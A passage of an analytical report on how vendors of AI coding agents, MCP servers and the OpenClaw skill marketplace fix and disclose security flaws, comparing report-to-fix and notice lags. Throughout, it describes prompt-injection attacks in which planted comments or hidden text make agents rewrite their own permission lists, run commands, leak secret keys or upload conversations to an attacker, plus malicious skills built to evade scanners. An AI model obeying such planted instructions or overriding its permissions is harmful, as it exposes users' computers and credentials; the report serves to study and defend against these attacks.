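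Anthropic also describes three flaws in how Claude Code started up, which it learned of between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it works there, but it read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings could include a hook, a command that runs automatically, so opening a stranger's project could run the stranger's command before the user had answered. The other two flaws were similar, and in each case Anthropic postponed the risky step until the user had agreed. Anthropic gives no separate dates for the reports or fixes, so these cases can't be included in the comparison of lags. The flaw involving hooks can't have existed before 30 June 2025, when hooks were introduced.

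### Installations that miss the fixes

Claude Code updates itself by default, so most users get a fix soon after its release. Pik identifies several groups who do not. Some companies pin a version, meaning they test it, install it everywhere and replace it on a schedule. Others, in regulated industries or on isolated networks, turn updates off entirely. Users who installed Claude Code through certain package managers have to update it by hand.

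An update replaces the program on disk, but a session that is already open keeps using the old version until somebody restarts it. An agent that works in the background for days can therefore remain vulnerable on a computer that appears up to date.

A team that installed version 2.1.92 on 4 April 2026 and kept it until 1 June would have an adoption lag of 53 days for the fixes of 9 April, 45 days for those of 17 April, and 4 days for those of 28 May. If fixes arrive evenly and a team updates every *T* days, its average adoption lag is *T*/2. At Backslash's rate of at least 30 fixes in about 63 days, a 30-day-old version lacks at least 14 fixes. Not all 14 would matter to every team, because many of the flaws depend on particular settings.

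Teams have good reasons to delay updates. CyberScoop reports that developers typically wait a week or more because new versions can be unstable. On 16 April, for example, Anthropic reversed a change from the day before because it had caused more requests to fail, according to the changelog. New versions can also introduce security flaws.

Silent fixes make this choice harder because a team cannot tell which release is urgent. For most of these flaws, the notice lag was zero because a changelog line described the problem on the day of the fix. But the line helped only people who read it, and attackers could read it too. Pik knows of no attacks that used these flaws. He advises companies to set a minimum version and have somebody check every changelog for security fixes. By 3 December 2026, Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* had recorded version 2.1.335, so a company that stopped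 updating when Backslash's review ended would be up to 173 versions behind.

### Advisories and forced updates in 2025

Anthropic had handled several earlier flaws more openly. In one, the list of commands that Claude Code treated as safe was so broad that an attacker could make the tool read a file and send out its contents without asking the user. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reproduces the advisory, dated 18 August 2025, which describes the flaw and thanks the outside researcher who reported it. The record lists the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10 and the first fixed version as 1.0.4.

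Anthropic also withdrew every version before 1.0.24 and forced those copies to update. This protected people who had pinned an old version, even if they hadn't acted on an advisory. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* lists at least one other flaw covered by the forced update, which let an attacker run a command without the user's approval. It also lists a flaw that let malicious web pages connect to Claude Code's extension for code editors. That flaw affected versions up to 1.0.23, which may be why Anthropic chose 1.0.24 as the cut-off.

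Anthropic could not sensibly force an update for each of the thirty-odd fixes of spring 2026, because companies would have lost the chance to test new versions before using them. Advisories would have been much less disruptive. Pik writes that Claude Code has no advisory feed, but the records from 2025 show that Anthropic already had a way to publish advisories.

Whether a flaw gets an advisory may depend on who found it. Outsiders reported the safe-command flaw of 2025 and the empty-list flaw, and both received CVEs. Anthropic says it found the null-byte flaw itself, and Pik attributes all the fixes in his review to Anthropic's own work, although the changelog lines checked here do not name a finder. If Anthropic mainly issues advisories for outside reports, the number of advisories depends more on how closely outsiders look than on how many flaws Claude Code has.

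## The same flaws reported to several makers of coding agents

If one company fixes a flaw in ten days and another takes a hundred, the difference may be that one researcher found an easier flaw or wrote a clearer report. Two researchers have reduced this problem by trying similar attacks on several coding agents. Johann Rehberger, who found many of the leaks in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilots, published a series on such agents in August 2025. Aonan Guan, who reported the holes in Claude Code's sandbox, attacked three agents that work inside the code-hosting site GitHub and published his results in April 2026. Even when the same researcher found the flaws, lags ranged from a few days to more than 21 months.

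### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger wanted to speed up vendors' fixes and draw attention to vendors that did not respond, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products. The table shows one flaw for each of nine products.

| Product | Report | Vendor's response | Fix, or status at publication | Report-to-fix lag |
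|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May 2025 | Rated it high severity, issued a CVE | 6 June 2025 | 11 days |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 4 or 5 July 2025 | Fixed it, declined a CVE | 17 July 2025 | 12 or 13 days |
| Kiro (AWS) | 15 July 2025 | Fixed it, issued no CVE | 1 August 2025, or by 5 August | 17 to 21 days |
| Cursor (Anysphere) | 30 June 2025 | Fixed it, CVE issued | 29 July 2025 | 29 days |
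| Amp (Sourcegraph) | July 2025, day missing | Fixed it "within a few days" | By 5 August 2025 | At most 35 days |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | 29 June 2025 | Was already tracking it, issued a CVE | 12 August 2025 | 44 days |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | October 2024 | Gave no update when asked | Open on 1 August 2025, fixed around then | About 10 months |
| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged it, then stopped answering | Open on 6 August 2025 | At least 122 days |
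| Jules (Google) | February 2024, for the underlying model | No fix in the model | Open on 15 August 2025 and that December | At least 21 months |

Vendors fixed six of the nine flaws within 90 days and one later, and the other two have no known fix. With the other six products included, the share fixed within 90 days could range from 40% of all 15, if none of those six were fixed in that time, to 80%, if all were. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Willison reviewed the first 15 posts and found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had left open for 90 or 120 days.

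The conflicting dates make little difference. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) gives 5 July for the Amazon Q report, a day later than Rehberger's blog does. The Kiro dates differ because AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the release date of the fixed version, while Rehberger gives a date by which AWS had addressed the flaw.

### Agents that could change their own permissions

GitHub Copilot, Amp and Kiro shared a weakness, so their lags are the fairest comparison in the series. Each agent could edit the file that listed the commands it was allowed to run without asking. A comment planted in source code could therefore make the agent add dangerous commands to that list and then run them on the developer's computer.

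Sourcegraph fixed this within a few days, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. AWS took 17 days and Microsoft took 44. Microsoft's release calendar may explain much of the difference. Microsoft released the fix on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month. July's Patch Tuesday came only nine days after Rehberger's report, and a fix that missed it would normally wait until 12 August. But Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft was already tracking the problem internally when the report arrived, so the company knew about it for at least 44 days before releasing the fix.

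In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, Rehberger says he tested Kiro on the day AWS released it, so the launch-to-fix lag is also 17 days, counting to AWS's release date for the fix. The fix may be incomplete, because AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that the flaw existed in both of Kiro's modes, Supervised and Autopilot, but promises a confirmation request only in Supervised mode.

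Rehberger also built AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads between code repositories through developers' coding agents. It carried separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. Up-to-date copies of Amazon Q and Kiro were both vulnerable to this kind of attack for only two days, from 15 to 17 July.

That December, The Hacker News (2025) reported on another set of about 30 flaws in AI coding tools. The attacks misused legitimate features of the code editor, so protecting the agent's settings file would not have been enough to stop them.

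### Commands that ran without approval

Amazon Q and Claude Code both had an overly broad list of commands that ran without approval. Anthropic fixed its version in 11 days. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger reports that AWS fixed the more serious of Amazon Q's flaws about as quickly, by requiring approval for a file-search command. Anthropic closed a similar gap in Claude Code's permission rules only in April 2026, nine months later.

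The two companies differed more in how they told users. AWS asked Rehberger to delay publication for four weeks so that it could assign a CVE, then decided the flaw did not qualify. It published its bulletin on 7 October, 82 days after the fix. Anthropic issued a CVE, but its advisory also came late, 73 days after its fix. Rehberger informed the public in his posts before either company did. Amazon Q had more than a million downloads, and its users had to restart or upgrade the plugin to get the fix.

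### Cursor and Gemini CLI

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could draw diagrams from text. Rehberger found that a diagram could load an image from an outside server, which allowed data to be exfiltrated the same way as in ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* records that Cursor's developers resolved the problem in 7 days but released the fix 22 days later, in version 1.3. The wait for a release made up more than three quarters of the 29-day lag. The CVE record, MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), appeared three days after the release.

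The first repair did not last, or was incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) describes the same kind of leak in Cursor 1.6 and all earlier versions, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589* places the fix in version 1.7. The second record appeared 95 days after Rehberger's report. If version 1.7 came out more than 90 days after the report, only Cursor's first mitigation met the 90-day limit, and the count of complete fixes within 90 days falls from six to five at most. The wording of the Cursor record suggests that the flaw never fully went away, whereas Rehberger argued in a talk announced by Wiz's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2026) that vendors repeatedly reintroduce such flaws.

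The launch-to-fix lag is unusually clear for Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a developer's terminal. Google released it on 25 June 2025, and every version was vulnerable until 25 July, 30 days later, according to BeyondMachines' *Gemini CLI vulnerability enables silent code execution via prompt injection*. Instructions in a project's files could make the agent run malicious code while hiding this from the user. The security company Tracebit, one of several independent finders of the flaw, agreed with Google to publish on 28 July, three days after the fix. The report-to-fix lag was at most 30 days, because nobody could test the public release before launch.

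### The flaws that stayed open

Devin is an agent that works on its own computer in the cloud. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* shows that instructions on a web page could make it download and run malware. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* describes several ways to steal the passwords and keys stored on that computer. Cognition, Devin's maker, had apparently blocked one of them, which used automatic link previews in Slack, but it did not answer Rehberger's questions about fixing the others.

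Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a profile online in August 2026, describes Devin as still running code, browsing and handling secrets by default without approval for each action, so the central weakness probably remains. But the profile is undated, so the firmly documented minimum is still 122 days.

The Google flaw involves text that people cannot see but Gemini models read as instructions. Rehberger reported it in February 2024. In December 2025 he wrote that Google had not addressed it in the model, and showed that it also affected Antigravity, a newer Google coding tool. Its status in late 2026 is unclear. Google repaired Gemini CLI in 30 days, which shows that the company could act quickly on a flaw in the program around the model.

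Four of Rehberger's posts are about Windsurf, another AI code editor, and two other finders have published timelines for it. Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) describes a flaw reported on 15 July 2025. Windsurf queued the report, said in September that it was still thinking about a solution, and had released none when Tenable published 91 days after the report. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes a similar leak, which HiddenLayer reported on 1 August and got no response about in 77 days. The editor followed the planted instructions even with automatic execution switched off.

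The later evidence on Windsurf is also discouraging. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks*, also online in August 2026, describes leaks that persist through the agent's memory. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* reports that in April 2026 the security company OX disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file change Windsurf's settings and run code without any user action. The makers of Copilot, Amp and Kiro had fixed a closely related flaw eight months earlier.

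Willison thinks vendors mostly left flaws open when closing them would have made the product much less useful. This fits Devin's unrestricted internet access, which lets it install software and read documentation. It also helps explain the short lags. In Claude Code, Amazon Q, Kiro, Amp and Copilot, the flaw bypassed an existing approval step, so the developers had something specific to repair. Devin had no such step, and adding one would have changed how people use it.

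For some of the flaws Rehberger found, low priority is a better explanation than difficulty. Devin could have stopped loading images from unknown servers with little inconvenience to its users, and Tenable suggested that Windsurf simply ask users before its agent opened a web page.

### Guan's reports on agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a code repository, such as a proposed change. Companies use it to run agents that review changes or answer bug reports, and these jobs often have access to secret keys. In Guan (2026), *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, instructions in a title or comment made three such agents reveal these keys on GitHub itself. Two of the attacks needed no action from the victim, while the third, on Copilot, required a developer to assign the agent a task that contained hidden text.

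| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | October 2025 | By November 2025, day missing | February 2026 |
| Severity | 9.3 out of 10, raised to 9.4 | Missing | No significant risk, in GitHub's first reply |
| Bounty | $100, in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, in March 2026 |
| Response | Blocked one command, expanded a warning | Added instructions to the model | Called it a known limitation |
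| CVE or advisory | None | None | None |

The month of the Copilot report and the timing for Gemini come from *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, a post on the small blog VibecodedThis, so they are less certain than the rest. If Anthropic blocked the command by the time it paid Guan, its first mitigation took between 1 and 60 days. GitHub had announced no fix when Guan published on 15 April 2026, 46 to 73 days after his Copilot report.

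Neither fix was complete. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* explains that Google told the model more firmly to resist such instructions but left it with the same tools. Anthropic's change reliably stopped one command, but Guan points out that others can expose the same data, though he did not test a full attack after the fix. He recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, separately found that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content.

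The bounties did not reflect severity. Anthropic rated its flaw critical but paid the least, and Google paid 13 times as much for a similar one. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Despite its critical rating, the attack on Claude mainly threatened repositories that had loosened this rule.

Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, that some users had pinned a vulnerable version and might never learn of the risk. None of the three companies answered Lyons's questions.

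### When the reasons for not fixing hold

GitHub called the exposure of keys a "previously identified architectural limitation". Some such limitations are real. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection, and no vendor can be expected to fix that in 90 days. This is a reasonable defense when the vendor has told users about the limitation and they can still use the product safely. GitHub's defense was weak because it had published no advisory, and the three safeguards it had built to prevent this theft gave users reason to think their keys were safe.

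Anthropic made a better version of the argument, replying that its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, it tells users to review only trusted changes and to require approval for outside contributors. Users who follow this advice are much safer, but Anthropic updated that section only after Guan's report, and people who had already installed the tool had little reason to read it again. Anthropic had also closed an earlier report by Rehberger, on Claude's ability to operate a computer, because a disclaimer already described the risk. A warning can justify leaving a flaw open in an experimental product whose users know they are testing it, but it is a poor substitute for a fix in a tool that runs automatically on other people's text.

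Other vendors argue that the user agreed to the action or had already lost control of the computer. PolicyLayer reports that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic declined CVEs in April 2026 because the user had to give permission. This argument is reasonable if the user saw a request for the specific action and could understand it. It doesn't apply to Amazon Q or Kiro, where the flaw was that the agent never asked. AWS refused a CVE for Amazon Q because the attack "first requires system compromise", and described the Kiro flaw as needing local access. But in Rehberger's demonstrations, a developer only had to ask about a project that contained a malicious comment. Programmers routinely download strangers' code, and an attacker can write that code without access to the programmer's computer.

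Windsurf made a related assumption, that users open only folders they trust. The editor asks whether they trust a new folder when they open it, and disables its AI features if they answer no. Tenable objected that this leaves those users without a coding assistant. The assumption is sound for a company's own code if outsiders cannot add to it, but it fails for open-source projects and for web pages that the agent reads after the user has answered. A user may trust a project enough to edit it without wanting the agent to follow instructions in every file.

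GitHub also said at first that it could not reproduce Guan's attack. Vendors must be able to reject reports of attacks that don't work, but a few failed tests are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack succeeds one time in five and attempts are independent, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). With 14 attempts, that chance falls below 5%. Some claims can be checked without running the model. Guan got his report reopened by using Copilot's code to show that GitHub had tried to hide the keys from the agent.

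Vendors can also describe a flaw too narrowly. OX Security told Cursor in October 2025 that its editor contained an outdated browser engine with 94 known flaws, and demonstrated one by crashing the editor. Cursor replied that users crashing their own editor was out of scope. That reply covered only the crash, but OX warned that the same memory error could let an attacker run code.

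## Add-ons by third parties: MCP servers and OpenClaw skills

Agents get many of their tools from outside developers, as ChatGPT did with its plugins in 2023. When one of these add-ons has a flaw, the company behind the agent can warn users or block the add-on, but usually only the add-on's maintainer can repair it. Thousands of add-ons use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread in early 2026, has a marketplace where almost anyone could publish an add-on.

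### Who is responsible for what in MCP

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced the MCP standard on 25 November 2024. To let agents use a database, for example, a developer writes an MCP server, a program that offers the database's functions as tools. An MCP client inside an application such as Claude or Cursor connects to the server, shows the model a description of each tool and passes the model's requests to the server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the official software development kits (SDKs) for building servers and clients almost half a billion times a month, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026).

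Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) makes applications responsible for getting the user's consent before they run a tool or share data with a server, but states that the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles". Server maintainers have to check the input their tools receive. They also choose how the server logs in to the services behind it, which is outside the specification, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains. If a server runs a malicious command because it failed to check its input, the protocol's developers cannot repair the server, and the client's maker can at most block the request.

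### Safeguards that arrived after launch

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) had no standard for authorization, the step in which a server establishes who is making a request and what they may do. It left clients and servers to agree on their own methods. This mattered little for local servers, which the client starts on the user's computer. Early users downloaded and ran local servers, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. The lack of a standard mattered more for remote servers, because strangers can send them requests. The first version already supported connections over the web, so anyone who ran a remote server had this problem from the start.

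| Revision | Days since launch | Main security changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | 121 | Authorization through OAuth 2.1, a widely used login standard |
| 18 June 2025 | 205 | Access tokens tied to one server, and a page of security advice |
| 25 November 2025 | 365 | Permissions requested as needed, and consent before a client installs or runs a local server |
| 28 July 2026 | 610 | Checks on which login service issued a response, and a ban on reusing credentials with another |

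In March, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a framework in which the user logs in and the client receives a token to show to the MCP server. In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) distinguished the MCP server from the login service that issues the tokens. It also required clients to specify which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes the consent rule that followed in November. The 2026 revision fixed a flaw that let a client confuse one login service with another.

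The lags in the table end when the text of the standard changed, and products adopt the changes later. In January 2026, Stack Overflow reported that the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the November one. Authorization also remained optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Optional authorization is sensible for a server that only provides public documentation, but it also lets other maintainers skip a safeguard their users need. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it. The July revision declared obsolete an older way for clients to register with login services, so that method should remain available until at least July 2027.

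*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) states that the concepts behind the July changes had been familiar in other login systems for many years. The safeguards therefore did not depend on new research, and MCP could have required more of them at launch, although a longer list of requirements might have discouraged early developers.

### Gaps in the design and bugs in a server

A maintainer can repair a bug in one server on a particular day, but a safeguard missing from the design has no single fix date, because every product built on that design may need its own repair.

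Of the 24 confirmed MCP flaws in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026), 18 involved input that the software had failed to check and three involved gaps in the protocol. Two of those three allowed DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a malicious web page reach programs on the visitor's computer. The paper traces these flaws to omissions in the first version of the specification. The official TypeScript SDK came with its protection against DNS rebinding switched off. Version 1.24.0 switched it on, but products built with the SDK got this protection only when their developers adopted the new version.

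People disagree about whether another feature of MCP's design is a flaw. MCP's SDKs start a local server by running the command in the application's configuration. This is harmless when the user wrote the configuration, but some web applications accept configurations from strangers, who can then run commands on the application's computer. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* says that OX asked Anthropic to change this, for instance by limiting the SDKs to approved commands. Anthropic declined, saying that the behaviour was expected and that developers were responsible for checking input. When OX published its findings in April 2026, three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch.

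Anthropic is partly right, because a client must run some command to start a local server, and a list of approved commands can be bypassed, as OX showed with Upsonic, one of the ten products. OX exaggerates when it writes that a change to the protocol would have protected everyone instantly, since each product would still have had to adopt the new SDK. But a safer default would have spared many developers from discovering the danger themselves, and the seven unpatched products suggest that leaving protection to developers works badly.

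Anthropic no longer owned the MCP standard when OX published, having given it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The changes listed for the July 2026 revision do not include a limit on these commands. If the behaviour counts as a flaw, the case is censored, with a lag of at least 610 days from launch.

### How quickly maintainers repair MCP servers

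*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence on repair times. They selected 100 server projects from GitHub, starting with the most popular, and searched both the projects and the US National Vulnerability Database (up to February 2026) for reports of flaws. They found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Of these flaws, 43 (81%) let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file.

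| Maintainers' response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired as a high priority | 33 | 62.3% |
| Repaired as a low priority | 8 | 15.1% |
| Responded but did not repair | 9 | 17.0% |
| Did not respond | 3 | 5.7% |

Maintainers repaired 41 of the 53 flaws, taking an average of 37.3 days from the first public report to the code change. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended, so their final lags will be longer. The 37.3-day average excludes these 12, so a fair average for all 53 needs to correct for them. Four of the 41 repairs did not stop the attack, which leaves 37 of the 53 flaws (70%) with a working fix.

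The average repair changed 204 lines of code in three or four files, so many of these flaws needed more than a quick correction. The measured lag starts with the first public report, so it leaves out any time when the maintainer knew about the flaw privately. It ends with the code change, before users install the fix.

Shi and colleagues propose a way to reduce the risk from a server that its maintainer has not yet fixed. Their tool, SpellSmith, adds security warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads, and makes the model reconsider each request before sending it. In a test with GPT-4o, this cut the number of attack prompts that succeeded at least once from 506 of 792 to one. Because the control is probabilistic and was tested on one older model, it could count as a first mitigation but not as a complete fix. It does show that a client's maker can reduce the risk without waiting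 for every server maintainer.

### What 24 flaws can establish

The dataset from He and colleagues began with 119 public records that matched "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". After removing duplicates and invalid entries, they excluded most of the rest because "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging. Of the 24 flaws that remained, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in SDKs. The dataset can't be used to measure lags, because 20 of the 24 records give only the year of disclosure.

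The small number of flaws also makes the percentages unreliable. He and colleagues classify 21 of the 24 flaws (87.5%) as high or critical. Even if the 24 were a random sample of all MCP flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from 68% to 97%. They rate three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as critical, but other public records rate two of these as medium and one as high. Using those ratings lowers the share of high and critical flaws to 79%.

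Which records a team counts matters even more. Shi and colleagues searched for the same acronym up to the same month, got 116 records, and judged 35 of them to be flaws in open-source MCP servers. He and colleagues counted 11 server flaws in nearly the same set of records, probably because the two teams defined a server flaw differently. Neither dataset can establish what proportion of MCP servers are vulnerable, because many servers have never had a security review.

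### Anthropic's own Git server

Anthropic's ready-made MCP servers at launch included one for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, so in this case one company controlled both the protocol and fixes to the server. The security company Cyata found three flaws in the Git server that let a planted instruction make an agent read or delete files elsewhere on the computer and, if the agent could also write files, run code.

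| Flaw | Report | First fixed version | Report-to-fix lag | Notice lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could create a repository in any folder | 24 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 93 days | 83 days |
| Ignored the limit to one repository | 24 June 2025 | 17 or 18 December 2025 | 176 or 177 days | 0 or −1 days |
| Passed unchecked options to Git | 6 July 2025 | 17 or 18 December 2025 | 164 or 165 days | 0 or −1 days |

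According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Anthropic classed the first report as merely informative after a day. It reopened the case on 24 July, after Cyata had shown that an attacker could run code, and accepted the report on 10 September, 78 days after the first submission. Fixing the last of the flaws took another 98 days. Cyata dates the fix to 17 December, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) places the first repair in version 2025.9.25. If that number is the release date, Anthropic fixed the first flaw 15 days after accepting the report and told users 83 days after the fix.

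For the other two flaws, attackers may have had up to a day to read the notice before users could install a fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), published on 17 December, advises users to install the fixed version "when it is released". OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) names version 2025.12.17 as the fix in one place and 2025.12.18 in another.

If these two flaws date from the launch, users were exposed for 387 or 388 days. But under Shi and colleagues' definition, the lag would be about zero, because the first public report and the fix came at almost the same time. Their average of 37.3 days could therefore leave out months of delay before the first public report in other cases too.

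Cyata published its findings on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026). Anthropic meant its server to be a model for other developers, and Techzine warns that servers which closely followed it before 18 December have the same flaws. Anthropic's update does not fix those servers, so each has its own fix date, if any.

### OpenClaw's quick patches

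OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer, where it can run commands, edit files and send messages. It was first called Clawdbot and then, briefly, Moltbot, according to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

OpenClaw's first serious CVE was CVE-2026-25253, in the web page from which users control the agent. The page accepted an address in a link without checking it and sent the user's access token there, so one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29, whose number indicates a release date of 29 January. The security company Hive Pro dates the first disclosure to 26 January. NVD published *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) on 1 February, and University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates public disclosure to 3 February. If the private report was made on 26 January, the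 report-to-fix lag was three days and the notice lag was three to five days.

Another flaw, made public on 6 February, let any program already on the computer change OpenClaw's settings without logging in and then run commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026) lists 2026.1.20 as the fixed version, so users who had delayed that update went about 17 days without knowing that it fixed a security flaw.

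The patches protected only people who installed them. ProArch's *OpenClaw One-Click RCE Vulnerability (CVE-2026-25253)* reports that more than 40,000 OpenClaw instances had been found by 3 February. An owner who had set up the agent in December and left it running had to hear about the flaw and then upgrade. Because of the name changes, someone who had installed Clawdbot might not have recognised a warning about OpenClaw.

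GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* explains that the attack worked even if only the user's own computer could reach OpenClaw, because the victim's browser opened the connection to the attacker. An attacker might also have stolen a user's token before the update was installed, so Hive Pro advised users to replace exposed credentials as well. No widespread exploitation had been confirmed when the University of Toronto issued its notice. For an installation that nobody maintains, the adoption lag has no upper limit, however quickly the developers release a fix.

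### The skill marketplace

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach the agent a task. A skill has all the agent's permissions. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, without a security review. The relevant flaw for measuring the lag is this lack of screening, because the malicious skills were harmful by design and had no maintainers who wanted to fix them.

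The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, and published the results on 5 February. It found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and a problem of any severity in 1,467 (36.8%). Human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and eight malicious skills were still available. Snyk's headline is misleading because it describes all 1,467 skills with any problem as "malicious payloads". Many of these skills had problems such as leaving a password in the text or reading untrusted web pages.

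The figure of 534 is also less certain than the figure of 76, because it comes from an automated scanner. Snyk reports that the scanner raised no false critical warnings on 100 popular skills. With a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be 3%, or about 120 false alarms in a scan of 3,984 skills, and the rate may be higher for less polished skills.

Other audits found very different rates of malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks. *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Snyk's 76 malicious skills come to 1.9%. The audits covered different collections and used different tests, so none of these figures gives the chance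 that a given skill is dangerous.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi Security publishes an audit of ClawHub, which finds 341 malicious skills |
| 3 February | ClawHub removes a malicious skill, but a variant stays online |
| February, day missing | ClawHub adds screening by VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan |
| March | JFrog reports a skill padded with 22 MB of filler to evade scanners |
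| Mid-May | The padded skill is still available, with a clean result from VirusTotal |
| 1 June | ClawHub announces that NVIDIA will help with screening |

The first mitigation came at most 27 days after Koi's audit. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* shows why removing skills one at a time had not been enough. After ClawHub took down the first fake tool, a variant of it collected nearly 100 installations.

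Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that the new checks had not blocked. Two delivered software that steals passwords and other data from Macs, using a method that closely matched the February attacks. The padded skill remained available for at least six weeks after JFrog publicly described it. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

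Better scanners might have caught these three, but a fourth skill showed a limit of any check at publication. It posed as a financial adviser and fetched its recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended after the skill passed review. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills fetched and ran outside content in this way. To control such skills, ClawHub would have to restrict what they can load while running, or the agent would have to treat whatever they load as untrusted.

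Removing a skill from the marketplace also does not clean the computers that already have it. According to Unit 42, some early malicious skills set up a scheduled task that kept contacting the attacker even after the user had deleted the skill. Those users remain exposed until somebody finds and removes the task, and ClawHub has no record of that date.

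## Known flaws at launch: Claude Cowork and Windows Recall

Most of the flaws described so far came to light after the product's release, but in two cases the company heard about a serious problem beforehand. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, with a data leak that a researcher had reported in an older Claude feature 79 days earlier. Microsoft postponed Windows Recall, which records what appears on a PC's screen, and made it generally available 311 days after the original launch date. Recall only stores and searches information, so it is not an agent, but its history shows what a delay can involve.

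### A leak through Anthropic's own address

Claude's chat app can write and run code to create files such as spreadsheets. Anthropic warned that prompt injection could make this feature run untrusted code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude’s File Feature Poses Security Risks*. The code runs in a sandbox that could connect only to a short list of approved domains by default. Anthropic called this setting "Package managers only", but the first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address through which other programs use Claude.

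Rehberger realised that this address accepts file uploads to any Anthropic account. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, an instruction planted in a document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with the attacker's access key, so the file went to the attacker's account. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, far more than the image addresses used in the ChatGPT leaks.

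Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. OpenAI had classed his first report on ChatGPT's memory the same way. On 30 October Anthropic reversed its decision, confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed a process error. Rehberger had suggested fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

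### The same leak in Cowork

Cowork lets Claude work on its own in a folder the user selects, for example to tidy downloads or turn screenshots of receipts into an expense list, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) describes. Anthropic built it in a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

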